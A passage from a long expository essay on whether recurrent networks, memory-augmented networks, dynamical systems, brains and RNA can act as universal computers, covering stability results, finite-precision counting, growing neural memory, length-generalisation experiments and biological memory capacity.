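Noise disturbs the activities at every step, and the rule itself may also be slightly wrong. For example, if the weight that should be 4 in the pop operation is 4.001, popping the stack 1, 0 gives about 0.2508 instead of 0.25, and further pops magnify the difference.

Mathematicians study this kind of sensitivity in dynamical systems, which consist of a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes. The dimension of a system is the number of quantities that make up its state, such as the number of neurons in a network. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar rule produces the same overall pattern of behaviour.

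In 1998 Cristopher Moore observed that the systems then known to simulate Turing machines were not structurally stable, meaning that small changes to their rules could change their overall behavior. Akhlaghpour reports that Moore conjectured that no universal system of finite dimension is structurally stable or "generic" (roughly, typical of systems of its kind). Akhlaghpour concludes that, if Moore is right, all dynamical systems of practical relevance are weaker than universal computers. This conclusion applies only to systems with a fixed number of variables, not to a machine that adds squares to its tape or a network that grows new neurons.

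Mathematicians have since proved a version of the claim about stability, while the claim about typical systems remains open in general. Cotler and Rezchikov defined what it means for a continuous system to simulate a Turing machine. Each configuration of the machine must correspond to a region of states rather than a single point, so that a small error in setting up the system doesn't change which configuration it represents. The regions may be smaller for some configurations than for others. The translation between configurations and regions must also be easy to compute, since otherwise it could perform the computation itself. They proved that, under this definition, no structurally stable system with a smooth and reversible rule can simulate a universal Turing machine.

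The proof relies on such a system having only finitely many "basic sets", which are the sets its states can settle towards. However large n is, a universal machine can store any one of n items forever. To simulate this, a system needs n regions that stay separate, and each must contain its own basic set. The number of basic sets therefore limits how many items a stable system can store indefinitely, much as the number of states limits a finite automaton.

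Cotler and Rezchikov also ruled out systems that preserve volume in a limited space, as many models of frictionless motion do. To simulate a counter, such a system would need infinitely many separate regions, each at least as large as the one before, and they wouldn't all fit.

But some smooth systems can simulate a universal machine in this sense, and Cotler and Rezchikov constructed one whose states are the points of a disk. Infinitely many regions have to fit into the disk, so most of them are extremely small. The system tolerates some error in every configuration, but the amount it tolerates can be arbitrarily small, so noise of a fixed size would still make the simulation fail.

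In *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations can robustly simulate Turing machines*, Graça and Zhong (2021) showed that even a rule for updating a single number can robustly simulate a Turing machine, provided the number can grow without limit. Such a system can represent the tape with larger and larger whole numbers, which stay the same distance apart, instead of finer and finer fractions. A neuron with a maximum firing rate can't do this, nor can a computer with a fixed number of bits for each activity.

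Cotler and Rezchikov conjecture that typical systems can't robustly simulate a universal machine either, but they have proved this only under a strong extra assumption about how the configurations are translated. The most recent evidence comes from Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, who studied the rule that replaces x with ax(1 − x), where a is a constant between 0 and 4. They start from x = 0.5 and record each later value as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. Each question corresponds to a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is "yes" if that string ever appears in the record.

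Rojas and Yampolsky proved that, for almost every value of a, an algorithm that can look up the digits of a can answer all such questions in polynomial time. The system is Turing-complete for some exceptional values, at least one of which is computable, but a randomly chosen a has zero probability of being one of them. They gave the algorithm access to a to avoid crediting the system with answers already stored in the constant, as they are in Siegelmann and Sontag's real weights.

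This result supports Moore's view for only one family of rules and one way of asking questions, so it doesn't settle the general conjecture. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025) lists as an open problem whether a physical device could realize universal dynamics to arbitrary precision.

### What networks with fixed precision can count

Recurrent networks trained for language tasks usually run at fixed precision, often 32 bits or fewer. They also take one step per symbol as the input arrives, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's network first stores the entire input and then computes for as many steps as the computation takes. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, asked what different kinds of network can do under these conditions.

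They found that some kinds can count and others can't. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the update of a memory cell has the form

new cell = f × old cell + i × change,

where the network sets f and i to values between 0 and 1. With both at 1, the cell can go up or down by one at each step. A simple recurrent network can also count if its activation function has no upper limit. But if the function squashes every activity into a fixed range, counting requires smaller and smaller differences, and the network remains a finite automaton.

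The same is true of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular alternative to the LSTM. It computes a weighted average of the old activity and a new value between −1 and 1, so the result can never leave that range.

At a fixed precision, the LSTM's counting has a limit, although Weiss and colleagues call it unbounded. A 32-bit floating-point number can count in ones up to 16,777,216, after which adding 1 no longer changes it. A stack stored in the number's digits reaches its limit much sooner. Weiss and colleagues estimate roughly 15 pushes, and by an exact count the number holds only 12 symbols. An LSTM with 32-bit numbers is still a finite automaton, but it can check strings far longer than any it is likely to be given.

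Weiss and colleagues then trained small LSTMs and GRUs to recognize strings made of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. A harder task added n c's after the b's, with n up to 50.

| Task | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | works well up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many when n is above 38 |
| Accuracy on test strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | works well up to n = 100 | accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
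| Accuracy on test strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The LSTMs had clearly learned to count, since individual memory cells rose steadily during the a's and fell during the b's. They failed on longer strings because f and i never quite reached 1. A cell might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by only 0.98 for each b, and over hundreds of symbols the difference adds up. The GRUs made mistakes even at lengths they were trained on, and none of their cells was plainly a counter.

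*Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found that GRUs counted less well than LSTMs. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), LSTMs learned to check strings with a single kind of bracket, which takes only one counter, but none of the recurrent networks did well with two kinds. Counting each kind separately isn't enough, because the string ([)] has the right number of each bracket but nests them wrongly. To reject it, a network has to remember the order in which the brackets were opened, which takes a stack. Siegelmann and Sontag's code shows that a stack can be stored in the digits of a neuron's activity, but Weiss and colleagues thought training was unlikely to find such a carefully arranged solution.

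## Adding neurons or memory cells during a computation

The networks in the previous section store a growing tape in the digits of a few numbers. The alternative is to give every neuron a fixed number of digits and let the number of neurons grow. Chung and Siegelmann (2021) proved in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* that 54 such neurons can simulate any Turing machine if they control two stacks of additional neurons that can grow without limit.

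### A growing memory module

Chung and Siegelmann divide the tape into two stacks, as in the two-stack machine described earlier, except that the square under the head belongs to the left stack.

For each part, the network itself holds only the 1 to p symbols nearest the head, in the digits of one neuron's activity. The number p can be any whole number from 2 up, but it stays the same however long the computation runs. All the other symbols go into a growing memory module, a stack of extra neurons that hold p symbols each.

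Suppose p is 3 and the left part of the tape has eight symbols. The network holds two of them, and two stored neurons hold the other six. The stack changes as the head moves.

| Move of the head | Left-hand symbols in the network | Stored neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 3 |
| Left | 3 | 2 |

The second move to the right would leave four symbols in the network, one too many, so the network pushes three of them onto the stack as a new neuron. The move to the left would leave none, so the network takes three symbols back and the module releases the neuron that held them.

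Two neurons link the network to each module. The pop neuron has the same value as the top stored neuron, and the push neuron is normally 0. After each tick of the network's clock, the module follows three rules:

- If the push neuron is above 0, the module adds a neuron with that value to the stack and resets the push neuron to 0.
- If the pop neuron is 0, the module removes the top stored neuron and gives the pop neuron the value of the next one.
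- If the pop neuron is 0 and the stack is empty, the module gives the pop neuron a default value, the code for p blank squares.

The third rule supplies new tape. Every symbol has a nonzero digit, so no stored neuron ever has the value 0, and 0 can therefore serve as a signal.

### Why 54 neurons are enough

For a Turing machine with q states and s symbols, including the blank, the network needs 2s + log₂ q + qs + 19 neurons, with the logarithm rounded up. Chung and Siegelmann apply this formula to a small universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols, which gives 8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54 neurons. The bracket checker from the first section would need 50 neurons if "accept" and "reject" count as states.

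Simulating the universal Turing machine would take 40 neurons with unlimited precision, but it takes 54 with bounded precision. According to the proof in the *Supplementary for Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), six of the 14 additional neurons track how many symbols the network holds, four carry values to and from the stacks, and four are the push and pop neurons. The total of 54 excludes the stored neurons, whose number grows with the tape.

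Each step of the Turing machine takes three ticks. In the first, the network identifies the current combination of state and symbol. In the second, it computes the new state and the new top of each stack, and in the third it puts these values in place. The network therefore simulates T steps in 3T ticks, however much the stacks hold, because it works only with their tops. When each neuron holds three symbols, the tenth stored neuron from the top can't change until the head has moved at least 28 squares.

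The 54-neuron network is much slower than this when it runs other machines' programs, because its small universal machine may need on the order of T⁶ steps to imitate T steps of another machine. For a computation of 1,000 steps, a network built for that computation needs 3,000 ticks, while the universal one may need about 10¹⁸. Chung and Siegelmann also prove that a network with an unlimited supply of neurons can imitate a faster universal machine, which needs only on the order of T log T steps.

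### What recruits the neurons

The network's weights determine when the push neuron rises above 0. The module's own rule, not the weights, creates a new neuron after the network has finished its update.

Chung and Siegelmann also describe a version without modules, in which all the stack neurons belong to the network from the start, so it can simulate only a Turing machine with a tape of fixed length. It needs ten more neurons for every p squares of tape, where p is the number of symbols each neuron holds. If p is ten, the universal machine takes 1,046 neurons for a tape of 1,000 squares and 10,046 for a tape of 10,000.

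The recurrent network alone is a finite automaton, but together with its modules it meets Akhlaghpour's condition for memory expansion. Their descriptor consists of the weights and the modules' rules, and neither limits the height of the stack. The stored neurons are all alike and need no weights of their own, so whoever supplies them provides only blank memory.

The definition doesn't specify where the neurons come from. A computer program would take them from the computer's memory, and a chip would need a reserve of unused ones. In both cases, each push or pop requires either connecting the pop neuron to a different stored neuron or shifting all the stored values along. Chung and Siegelmann cite the birth of neurons in the adult hippocampus as a biological parallel, but that doesn't show that brains use new neurons as a stack.

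Hobbs and Siegelmann (2015), in *Implementation of universal computation via small recurrent finite precision neural networks*, had already designed a network of 52 fixed-precision neurons. They describe it as equivalent to a universal Turing machine with bounded memory, and say that larger calculations would use external memory or recruit more neurons. The 52 neurons include all the network's memory, so this result differs more from the 54-neuron one than the similar counts suggest. If each neuron held 32 bits, the network would hold 208 bytes. Such a network is a finite automaton that, like a small computer, can run any program that fits in its memory.

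A network with few neurons can also depend on memory that grows elsewhere. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) claims that 13 neurons with bounded precision can simulate any Turing machine. But its construction represents the machine's configuration as an array with an entry for every combination of tape square, symbol, state and head position. A longer tape needs a larger array and a larger set of weights to act on it.

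### Spreading over identical cells

A cellular automaton needs no module to recruit memory, because a pattern can spread over cells that all follow the same rule. A single row of cells can run the bracket checker. Each cell holds one of the four tape symbols and a mark that gives the head's state, or "no head" if the head is elsewhere. With five head states, a cell has 4 × 6 = 24 possible conditions. At each tick, the cell with the head updates its symbol according to the checker's table and changes its mark to "no head", while the neighbour on the side the head moves to takes the new state as its mark. Every other cell stays as it is. A cell's next condition therefore depends only on its current condition and those of its two neighbours.

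The rule works for a row of any length, but the row must already extend as far as the head will go, or something must keep lengthening it. A row of N cells has only 24^N configurations, so it is a finite automaton.

A neural network could work in the same way if it consisted of identical groups of neurons, each connected only to its neighbours. Its descriptor would give the weights of one group and the pattern of connections. But in most trained networks, each neuron has its own weights, so someone has to find new weights before enlarging the network.

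### Memory that a network can learn to use

Training usually adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each chosen to slightly reduce the error. This doesn't work directly for growing memory modules, because a push either happens or doesn't. Other stack-augmented networks use gradual operations. In one design, the network assigns probabilities to pushing, popping and doing nothing, and the new stack is a blend of the three results. Chung and Siegelmann say such networks can easily imitate growing memory modules and are therefore Turing-complete too.

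That applies to ideal stacks. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) compares several networks of this kind and lists what each could compute if its memory were exact and could grow. But one of them, a transformer called StackTrans that has a stack, is a finite automaton in the version its designers run.

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network a table of memory instead of a stack. The network, called the controller, reads and writes N locations, each of which holds a short list of numbers. A read head doesn't pick one location. It gives each location i a weight w(i), with all the weights adding up to 1, and receives the weighted sum

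r = w(1)M(1) + w(2)M(2) + … + w(N)M(N),

where M(i) is the content of location i. Writing changes each number in a location as follows:

new M(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a.

Here e controls how much the head erases and a is what it adds. If the controller writes 0 to a location that holds 1, a weight of 1 replaces the number completely, while a weight of 0.9 leaves 0.1 behind. Ordinary training works because small changes in the weights have small effects.

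The controller can direct a head to locations whose content resembles a given pattern, or shift it a step or so, much as a Turing machine moves its head. After each shift, another operation sharpens the head's weights over the memory locations, because otherwise its position would gradually blur.

Graves and colleagues trained the system to copy sequences of up to 20 random items. It learned to write each item to the next location, return to the start and read them back in order. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 items with very few mistakes. With 120 items, it repeated one item, so every later item came one place late. An LSTM without the extra memory failed soon after 20 items.

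The memory had 128 locations, and a sequence longer than that would wrap around to the beginning and overwrite earlier items. Each location held 20 numbers, so at 32 bits per number the whole memory was about 10 kilobytes.

### Enlarging the memory after training

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced a later version, the differentiable neural computer. It records the order in which it wrote to its memory locations, so it can follow that order forwards or backwards. It also gives every location a "usage" score between 0 and 1 and uses these scores to direct new writing to free locations. The controller can free locations it no longer needs, as a computer reallocates memory (Wayne and Graves, *Differentiable neural computers*, 2016). In one test, a system with ten locations copied a series of sequences with 50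 items in total by reusing them.

One task was to follow routes through a network of stations. After training on random networks, the system received part of the London Underground, described as 84 connections, and wrote each connection to a separate memory location. It followed random seven-step routes with 98.8% accuracy, but found the shortest route between two stations four steps apart with only 55.3% accuracy.

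The trained weights do not depend on the number of memory locations, so Graves and colleagues could train a system with 256 locations and test it with other numbers without retraining. With more locations, it could handle larger networks of connections. The researchers suggest that a system could in principle have unbounded memory if it automatically added locations whenever the existing ones were nearly full. Such a rule would do the same job as Chung and Siegelmann's module, but in the experiments the researchers chose the number of locations.

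A larger memory doesn't always help in practice. Ofner and Kern (2021) note that networks with extra memory often fail on inputs longer than those in training. They found that restricting the controller's states improved performance on longer inputs and made it possible to enlarge a differentiable neural computer's memory after training.

Search by content is also limited in principle. A location with a fixed number of bits can hold only finitely many patterns, so content alone can't distinguish an unlimited number of locations. A finite control that has to name each cell directly has the same problem, as discussed earlier. A system avoids this problem by moving from its current location to the next one, or to the one written after it.

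*Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a single network with fixed weights Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some initial memory state makes the network emulate that machine exactly. This requires "unbounded effective memory", meaning infinitely many possible memory states. Recurrent networks, Neural Turing Machines and differentiable neural computers can meet the condition as classes, because their designs allow any size, but a particular network with finite precision and a fixed memory can't.

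Like Akhlaghpour's condition, this one is necessary but not sufficient. Zhuge and colleagues mention adding parameters and extending the context as ways to approach it, although new parameters, unlike blank tape, can contain part of the solution. The prototypes in *Neural Computers* generate video of a computer screen. They are still far from the goal and are unreliable even at simple arithmetic.

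### Does training find these solutions?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran an early large test of this in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. They trained the models on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The models included recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with a stack or a tape large enough for every test. For some of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of correct output symbols in the best of ten training runs.

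| Task | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

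Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks shown. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% as success.

The results largely match the theory. The first task needs only a finite automaton. A single stack suits reversing a string but not writing it twice, because it returns the symbols in the wrong order. The networks with a stack also learned to reverse strings in the expected way, by pushing every symbol and then popping them all. LSTMs did well at sorting because it only requires counting how often each symbol appears. No network, even with a tape, learned to multiply, which takes more steps than these networks had time for.

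These results come from small networks trained from scratch, and the transformers could not write intermediate text and read it back. Delétang and colleagues caution that a failure shows only that their training did not find a solution. Success at 500 symbols also does not prove that a network would succeed at every length.

They suspect the transformers failed because of how these models represent positions. A transformer receives a code for each symbol's position, and inputs longer than those in training contain new codes. Later work has made some transformers do better, and *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports "perfect length generalization" in tiny ones. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), several kinds of model learned to use tools for reading and writing memory, including commands that change files. With these tools, recurrent networks and state space models,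 which both carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, handled longer inputs much better than transformers did.

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, repeated the 15 tasks with a new kind of memory and a stricter standard of 99%. Of the training runs that had mastered the short inputs, 27 of 30 with the new system also succeeded on inputs of up to 500 symbols, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for transformers. The LSTMs succeeded only on tasks that a finite automaton can solve.

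He and Wu built the memory by hand and trained only the controller. The memory stores each record under the current reading of a counter. To reverse a string, the controller moves the counter forward one step for each symbol it receives, then backward one step for each symbol it writes, and retrieves what it recorded the last time the counter had the same reading. The controller never receives the reading itself, so, unlike a transformer that depends on position codes, it encounters no situations in long inputs that don't also occur in short ones.

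The counter consists of rings that advance together. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions return to the same combination only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. Once training was finished, He and Wu replaced them with rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which together have 1,062,347 combinations. Systems trained on strings of at most five symbols could then reverse a string of a million symbols without error.

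The controller's rule didn't change, but He and Wu had to supply the larger rings, and the memory also had to store a record for every symbol. When a string is too long for the rings, different symbols share a reading and the system retrieves the wrong ones. If the rings have 60 combinations and the string is 120 random bits, the system should get the first 60 answers right and half of the rest, which is 75% overall. In the tests, accuracy on strings that were too long differed from predictions like this one by an average of 0.27 percentage points.

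## Whether a brain can add memory inside the skull

An artificial network can get new memory from a stack module, a bigger table or a longer row of cells. A brain would have to get it from living tissue, write to it at will and read it back before the computation ended, which for most thinking means within seconds or minutes. Brains change throughout life, but no measured process supplies blank storage on demand at that speed. Two theories describe in detail how biology could do it, one with groups of neurons and the other with RNA. They show that biological parts could form a universal computer, but nobody has observed either mechanism working this way in a brain.

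### What activity and synapses can hold

The quickest kind of memory is neural activity that continues after its cause has ended, as in the loops of on/off neurons that McCulloch and Pitts described. Other neurons can respond to it at once, and new input can overwrite it. But it uses existing neurons, and other neurons can distinguish only a limited number of firing rates in each. A brain that relied on activity alone would therefore be a finite automaton, by Kleene's counting argument.

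Synapses can hold far more. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many different strengths one synapse can have in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, and measured the heads of its spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. A larger head means a stronger synapse. In a few places, one neuron had made two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

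Head sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8%, while the largest head in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. An observer who must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time could distinguish about 26 sizes across that range. A head that can take any of 26 sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

Later estimates are lower. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the same rat data without assuming a particular level of noise. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* compares several mammals. The last column of the table gives each estimate multiplied by 10^14, a common figure for the number of synapses in a human brain.

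| Estimate | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse | Total for 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 26 | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues | 24 | 4.1 to 4.59 | 51 to 57 terabytes |
| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* | 4 to 10 | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 terabytes |

The totals are rough, since synapses elsewhere in a human brain may differ from those in a rat's hippocampus. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) gives an upper bound of about 50 terabytes and compares it with Zheng and Meister's estimate that human thought and behaviour handle only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. The estimate is contentious, but even at a thousand times that rate, a lifetime's intake would fit into the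 smallest total in the table. A brain may therefore have plenty of spare room for a long computation, but the amount is fixed, and the brain also has to be able to use it quickly.

Precise changes to a synapse are slow because signals often fail to cross it. If each incoming spike succeeds with probability p, averaging out the noise to a relative error of c takes

n = (1 − p)/(pc²)

spikes. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.083, Bartol and colleagues get 1,306 spikes, which take about 22 minutes at one per second or 52 seconds at 25 per second. A more reliable synapse with p = 0.5 needs 145. The brain may make cruder changes faster, but then each synapse holds fewer bits.

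### New synapses and new neurons

Growing a new synapse could store more information than adjusting an old one. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives an upper bound equal to the logarithm of the number of places where the synapse could have grown. With 1,000 possible places, the synapse's location could hold up to about 10 bits. But to use those bits, the brain has to recover them from the spikes that the synapse helps cause.

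Growth is also slow. According to Cook, spines often take days to appear, and the hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks. A brain can use new synapses to keep what it learned this week, but they form too slowly to hold the next symbol of a calculation. Because old spines disappear as new ones grow, turnover alone doesn't add memory capacity.

The brain adds neurons even more slowly. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* cites Spalding and colleagues, who dated neurons by the radioactive carbon in their DNA and estimated that an adult human hippocampus gains about 700 a day. That is 0.004% of the neurons in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where the new ones form. Within the part of the population that renews itself, new neurons only replace those that die. Other neurons die without replacement, so the total falls with age.

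Researchers have long disputed whether adults make many new neurons. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* cites a survey in which 84% of 57 studies supported the idea. *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025) added direct evidence of dividing cells that could produce neurons, but they appeared in only five of the 14 adult samples, according to Popular Science's *Even old brains can make new neurons, study suggests*. A neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains* thinks the question remains open.

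Even if the higher estimates are correct, the brain has nothing like Chung and Siegelmann's growing stack, where a new neuron works as soon as the network needs it. A new neuron in the hippocampus takes weeks to mature and connect, and no known mechanism lets the brain add one on demand in the middle of a thought.

### Gallistel and King's argument

Randy Gallistel and Adam King argued in their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain* that cognition needs a read-write memory separate from the processor. One of their examples is a desert ant that wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, which requires it to keep a running record of its distance and direction from the nest. Nobody can know in advance which values the ant will need to store or which it will later need to combine.

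Suppose an animal distinguishes 1,000 distances and 360 directions, giving 360,000 locations. If it needed a separate circuit for the route between each ordered pair of locations, it would need about 130 billion circuits, which is more than the number of neurons in a human brain. With a read-write memory, it could store any location as a 19-bit symbol and use one circuit to work out the route between any two.

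The second part of the argument concerns what synapses store. In the standard account, learning strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together. *Cellular computation and cognition* summarizes Gallistel's objection that memory contains facts about the world, such as distances and amounts, and that associations alone can't capture these, especially numbers. A connection might be strong because of many weak experiences or a few intense ones, and its strength doesn't show which.

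This argument supports a memory that the brain can write to and read, but implies little about how large that memory must be. A 6502 processor with a fixed 64 kilobytes of memory has the separation between processor and memory that Gallistel and King argue for. So even if they are right, the brain may be unable to add memory.

Most neuroscientists think synapses do store memories. The introduction to *What is memory?*, a collection of articles, refers to "a clear consensus" that memories reside in particular groups of synapses. Defenders of this view can point out that a synapse with two dozen possible strengths can store more than an on/off switch, and that many synapses together can represent a number more precisely than one can. A fuller reply would show how ordinary synapses could hold symbols that a separate control writes and reads, and the assembly calculus provides such a construction.

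### A tape made of neurons

Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues published the assembly calculus in 2020. Its basic unit is the assembly, a large set of neurons whose joint firing represents an object, an idea or a word. *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) lists five operations:

- Project: an assembly fires repeatedly and creates a linked assembly in another brain area.
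- Reciprocal-project: the new assembly also forms links back to the original.
- Associate: two assemblies in the same area fire together and come to share more neurons.
- Pattern-complete: part of an assembly fires and sets off the rest.
- Merge: two assemblies in different areas create a third, with links in both directions.

These operations arise from a simple model of neurons, now called NEMO. Each area contains n neurons with random connections, and at each step only the k neurons with the strongest input fire. If one neuron fires just before another, the synapse from the first to the second grows stronger by a fixed percentage. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) typically uses a million neurons per area.

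The 2020 proof that assemblies can carry out a Turing machine's computation used an outside program, with variables, loops and conditional statements, to determine when each area could fire. Akhlaghpour objected to this because the program acted as the Turing machine's control. Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala removed the program in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain* (2023). In their version, when one area fires, it activates special neurons that silence or release other areas, so the wiring sets the order of the steps.

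The finite control has one assembly for each state, each symbol and each combination of the two. When the assemblies for the current state and symbol fire, they activate the assembly for their combination, which then activates the one for the next state. Dabagia and colleagues trained a simulated network to test whether numbers are divisible by 3, showing it each transition 15 times. As it read the digits of 30471, it went through the correct remainders, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0. Networks with large enough areas stayed nearly perfect on long numbers, while those with smaller areas made more mistakes as the numbers got longer.

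The network represents the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the head. Each stack is a chain of assemblies that cycles through three areas. Each assembly links to the next one and to the assembly for its symbol.

To pop the stack, the network lets area 2 fire. The link from the top assembly then activates the second assembly in the chain, which becomes the new top and activates its own symbol. To push a symbol, the network lets area 3 fire. New input creates an assembly there, which becomes linked to the old top and the symbol's assembly because it fires together with them. Three areas are necessary to keep the links one-way, because with two, the old top could activate the new one.

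This construction answers Gallistel and King in principle, since synapses hold the symbols and a separate control writes and reads them. It also needs only a difference between strong and weak links, not 26 precise strengths. But links must form within a few rounds of firing, and the proof assumes that every operation has its own distinct input pattern from which to create a new assembly.

The tape can't expand during a computation either. The theorem requires ten areas of at least 2T² neurons each to run a Turing machine for T steps. A run of 1,000 steps needs at least 20 million neurons in total, and a run of a million steps needs at least 2 × 10^13, about 200 times as many as a human brain has. The theorem's limits on how fast synapses may change require even larger areas. The number of neurons needed depends on the length of the run, even if the tape stays short, because every push creates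 a new assembly and the construction never recycles the old ones.

These numbers probably overstate what such a network would need, because simulated networks memorized longer sequences than the theorems guarantee. But Dabagia and colleagues simulated only sequences and finite automata, not a whole Turing machine. Since the same random rule generates areas of any size, a larger network would not need a new program. But the model has no process that adds neurons, so someone has to choose the size before the run begins.

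*Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) describes another network that can implement a universal Turing machine, this one using synapses that change quickly under the control of other signals. In a simulation, the network learned to tell which of ten Turing machines it was observing. This tested whether it could recognize rules and did not address where a longer tape would come from.

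Experiments support parts of this model. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025) recorded from several brain regions in rats and found neurons that responded to an assembly as a whole (*Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*). Dabagia and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which rats had to alternate between two paths through a maze. The sequence of hippocampal activity while a rat waited predicted which path it would take, even when it was about to choose the wrong one. Brains therefore form assemblies and run through them in order, but no experiment has shown a brain using them as a tape.

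### A computer made of RNA

Akhlaghpour looks for expandable memory inside cells. RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, so each position can hold two bits. A cell can lengthen the chain by adding nucleotides at the end or inserting a new stretch, and the chemistry is the same however long the chain is. Charles Bennett noticed the resemblance to a tape in the 1970s and proposed a Turing machine made of such molecules.

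A molecular Turing machine would need an extremely elaborate enzyme as its head, and Akhlaghpour doubts that biologists could have overlooked one. The RNA theory therefore uses combinatory logic, which can compute anything a Turing machine can but needs no head. An expression in combinatory logic is a string of letters and parentheses. Each letter, called a combinator, is an instruction for rearranging the terms that follow it. A term is either one letter or everything inside a pair of parentheses. Four combinators are enough for any computation.

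| Combinator | What an enzyme would do | What cells are known to do |
|---|---|---|
| F x y → y | delete a term | cut pieces out of RNA routinely |
| C x y z → x z y | swap two terms | sometimes join pieces of RNA in a new order |
| W x y → x y y | copy a term | copy the RNA of some viruses directly, though many species have no dedicated enzyme for this |
| B x y z → x (y z) | enclose two terms in parentheses | cut and join RNA, but not insert the paired strands this would require |

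For example, the string C F x y reduces in two steps:

C F x y → F y x → x

C swaps x and y, and then F deletes y, so C F picks the first of two terms, while F alone picks the second. A program can use C F as "true" and F as "false" to choose what to do next.

W is what lets the memory grow. Starting from four letters, two steps give

W W (W W) → W (W W) (W W) → (W W) (W W) (W W).

Removing the unnecessary parentheses around the first term leaves the original string with another (W W) on the end. The same steps apply again, so the string grows forever. A separate enzyme could carry out each rule without information about the strand's length or the other enzymes' activity.

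To find where a term ends, the enzymes have to match brackets, which no finite automaton can do at every depth of nesting. Akhlaghpour's solution relies on RNA folding. Two stretches of the same strand stick together if their nucleotides pair up in reverse order, as GGAC and GUCC do, and the part between them forms a loop. If one stretch stands for an opening parenthesis and the other for the closing one, folding brings the two together. Real RNA often folds into loops within loops, as nested brackets require. An enzyme can then delete a whole term by cutting at the base of its loop, however much the loop contains.

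W, which copies a term of any length, is the hardest of the four operations, so Akhlaghpour also proposes a version without it. There, the cell keeps making RNA copies of the program from its DNA, as it does with ordinary genes. One strand can carry an address at one end, and another can carry the matching sequence. When the two meet, one cut and two joins insert the first into the second. A program that contains the sequence matching its own address can therefore call itself repeatedly, using up one fresh copy each time. This recursion, together with B, C and K (which does the same as C F), is enough to simulate any Turing machine.

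Akhlaghpour wrote a program for adding two numbers of any size. It consists of two strands, 2,518 and 202 nucleotides long, and computing 6 + 2 takes at least four copies of the first and five of the second. In simulations with numbers up to a million, the number of operations grew only with the logarithm of the larger number.

Even so, one addition takes on the order of 10,000 cuts and joins. The spliceosome, the molecular machine that removes unwanted pieces from RNA, needs about 30 seconds to make two cuts and one join, so it would take more than a day to do the addition one operation at a time. Enzymes could work in parallel, but Akhlaghpour accepts that a cell would need either much faster editing or more efficient programs to support thought this way. Writing is less of a problem because a cell can make RNA at 36 to 200 bits per second, about as fast as speech conveys information.

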